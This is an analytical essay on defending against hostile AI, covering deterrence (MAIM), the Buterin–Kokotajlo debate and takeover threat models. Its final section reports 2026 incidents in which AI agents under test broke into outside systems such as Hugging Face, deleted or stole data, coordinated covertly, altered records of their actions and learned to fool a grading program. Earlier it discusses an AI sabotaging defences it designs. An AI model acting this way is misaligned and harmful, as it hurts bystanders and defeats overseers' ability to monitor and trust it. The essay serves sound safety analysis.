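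A shared defence written by the attacking AI could spread harm as widely as the compromised SolarWinds updates did. This risk is a reason to protect populations with defences that people can test without AI, such as air filters, stored water and hand-operated valves. Few people can thoroughly check complicated software, so they should start with the systems that control weapons, power and large datacentres.

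### The case for stopping dangerous AI at the source

Some people think all these defences would fail against an AI more capable than its opponents. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The essay's catalogue abstract gives four reasons why even powerful and well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect the world from a bad one:

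1. Attack is easier than defence in many areas.
2. People would not trust the good AGIs enough to let them do what was necessary.
3. The good AGIs would have limited resources.
4. A complete defence would also have to stop people from creating bad AGIs, and that is a different task from resisting them.

The second reason, as Barten and Martin point out, is that defensive AI would have to obey the law. Suppose a defensive AI learns that a hostile one is running in a foreign datacentre. If the defender worked for a security company, it could do little outside its client's own computers. If it worked for the police, it could act only within the country and only after a crime. If it worked for the army, breaking into the datacentre might start a war. The hostile AI could meanwhile steal money, copy itself onto other people's machines and blackmail anyone who got in its way. The defender would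 have some advantages, such as public trust and help from the authorities, but it would usually have to act after the attacker.

Barten and Martin also explain how several good defences can give poor protection overall. An attacker who must get through three independent layers, with a 10 percent chance at each, succeeds one time in a thousand. But if the attacker can win through any one of hacking, a pathogen or control of weapons, with a 10 percent chance for each, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. Population defence and selective defence both mostly add protection within one area, so neither solves this problem alone.

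Byrnes sees only a few ways out. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, use friendly AGIs that act without waiting for human permission and do not accept correction, or build an enormous defence after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. In his abstract, Byrnes rates all of these as unlikely, and he does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or resilience to be enough. This is a strong argument against relying on defences, but it also offers little hope for prevention.

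Others are more hopeful about prevention. *Keep The Future Human* argues that people "absolutely will not control" superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task. Kokotajlo thinks it might be safe for weaker AI systems to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones are aligned. Kokotajlo wants governments to regulate AGI together and thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

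The comparison with murder supports a stricter policy than it first seems to. Police catch most murderers after the crime, and society survives the murders they fail to prevent. If an AI had already taken over, nobody could enforce the law against it. Prevention would have to work like explosives control, where the authorities decide in advance who may have the ingredients.

### Deterring the builders

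"Superintelligence Strategy", by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, avoids the problem of deterring an AI by deterring the governments that might build one. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals because it might either dominate them or lose control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start.

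Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying to secret sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on datacentres. They think the great powers would already behave this way. They have little faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it. They also fear that officials would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control if they thought a rival was about to win. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

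MAIM applies the stability argument to datacentres instead of cities. Burying the largest datacentres could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to bury them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They also want datacentres built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

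This is awkward for selective defence. ARI, an advocacy group, wants the United States to list AI as critical infrastructure, which would normally mean making it harder to attack. A government could perhaps guard its datacentres against criminals but leave them open to missiles. That distinction is much harder to make with hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists, but the same security would keep out the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends. Inspections might solve this, as the proposal includes AI inspectors that would report only whether a datacentre was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

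Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that measuring another country's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. In July 2026 OpenAI took about a week to discover what its own models had done. Foreign spies would be looking for something larger, such as a huge training run, but they would have far less access.

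*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds three objections. MAIM works only if every important government already believes in it. It is probably temporary, because better chips and methods will let smaller projects do the same work. And it could make AI more dangerous, since each country would want systems that strongly favoured it and policed its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that countries would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into a stable form of deterrence. Their argument is a good reason to agree on warnings and inspections, but a weaker reason to expect the threat of sabotage to deter countries for long.

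The other part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track where they go, and require chips that can report their location. This seems feasible because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Controlling the models is harder, because anyone can already download models that are only a few months behind the best in cyber ability. Neither part of the strategy would stop an AI that had already escaped from its makers.

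### The dispute over AI 2027

The most direct debate about whether defences could work against a superintelligent attacker took place between Buterin and Kokotajlo in 2025. Buterin accepted most of Kokotajlo's scenario for the sake of argument and questioned only the ending. He thought it inconsistent that the leading AI gains enormous powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He wrote that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

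He then described how defenders could counter the attacker's three main tools. A pathogen could not easily spread unnoticed if sensors routinely checked the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences. Hacking should eventually favour defenders. If 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for a system that keeps people alive, he argued, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes. People facing a persuasive AI would have slightly weaker AIs of their own to analyse its claims.

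Buterin did not conclude that people would win easily. He admitted that his arguments about disease do not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones. He also listed three conditions for success:

- Local authorities, and not only puppets of the hostile AI, run physical security.
- The AI cannot hack every country's defences at once.
- The AI does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

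Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that people can think of. This is hard to answer, but it doesn't help in choosing between defences because it counts equally against all of them. Demski's more specific objection is that the best AIs in the scenario are all on the same side, and they would be designing the filters, sensors and secure programs. They could fail to produce whatever might stop them, or produce a poor version.

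Kokotajlo agreed, and added that secure computers would not be enough. If France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. A friendly AI six months behind might also be too late. The care needed to make an AI friendly would probably delay a company by more than three months, so the most careful company would tend to fall behind. But he accepted that a real conflict might be messier than the quick attack in the scenario.

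Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, defended Buterin on several points. Factories, filters and robots take years to install, so a six-month delay might not matter much. An AI that held back good defensive ideas could also be caught. Davidson suggested asking the AI and human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences. If the experts listed an excellent defence that the AI had left out, its makers would have reason to suspect it and could train it to stop holding back.

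Kokotajlo answered that many people worry that AI companies are gaining too much power, and experts could easily list reforms the companies have not adopted, yet the public has not agreed that this proves bad intentions. The staff of an AI company might likewise see that its AI had neglected some defences without agreeing that it was hostile. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that pressure from the whole company would be much more effective than complaints from a few outsiders. Kokotajlo conceded this, but expected the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to worry.

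Davidson's test would probably catch an AI that left air filters off its list. It would be less likely to catch one that supplied subtly faulty filters, so somebody would still have to test the products. Davidson also hoped that one hostile AI might betray the others for a reward, since courts and contracts could make people's promises believable. Finnveden thought that people were unlikely to offer enough and that the AIs might agree to share the world among themselves.

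Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everybody else. Kokotajlo said there would be more hope if progress were slower, or if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. Both think a large lead makes defence harder, and they mainly disagree about how likely one is. If they are right, keeping several independent developers close in capability helps every kind of defence, and merging them into one national project would be risky. But having several developers does not help if they all make the same mistakes, and each might cut corners to keep up.

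### Break-ins during the tests of 2026

In 2026, AI models entered real outside systems without anybody telling them to. Most cases happened while companies were testing the models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards turned off. The table covers the five cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in the most detail.

| AI system | Copies involved | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | About 700 | Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, and four accounts on other services |
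| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | One | 15 systems that installed a harmful program, and a security company whose database the model entered |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | One in each of four runs | A real company with a name like that of the fictional target |
| An internal Anthropic research model | One | Unrelated accounts, until the model recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | One | Outside systems, after the model tried and failed to abandon its task |

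Other companies have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

These cases show that an AI can harm bystanders whom no planner would have listed for protection. Opus 4.7 downloaded users' data and deleted records at a company whose only connection with the test was its name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company had to advise its users to replace the digital keys to their accounts. Selective defence relies on guessing which targets an attacker will value, but these models did not choose targets for their value. The harm they did is therefore a reason to give everybody basic security.

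Anthropic attributed its four incidents to recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It found no cooperation between copies, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the cases do not show a strategy of conquest.

The OpenAI case was more alarming. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and some altered records of what they had done. Platformer reports that a few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents attacked to get the answers to a test. The outside investigators later found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the grading program, which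 never checked for what they were trying to hide.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident comes to a takeover. Cotra also expected that by early 2027 agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Cotra's concern is reasonable, because cooperation, concealment and persistence would be as useful for a large goal as for cheating on a test. However, these incidents give no evidence that the models had a large goal.

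In July nearly 1,400 technology workers, including the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown to allow more time to deal with such problems. The incidents support them in one respect, because better control at the source would have protected every bystander at once. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

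But OpenAI's test was supposed to be isolated, and the agents got out. The companies were also slow to notice. Anthropic found its January incident in August. Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents on 13 July, six days before an alarm at OpenAI led the company to discover the attack. Hugging Face used openly available AI models to help contain the damage and work out what had happened, which is the kind of defence Buterin recommends. It is less clear how much the defenders did to end the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that most of the agents, including those coordinating the others, had suddenly stopped the day before the lockout, and nobody knows why.
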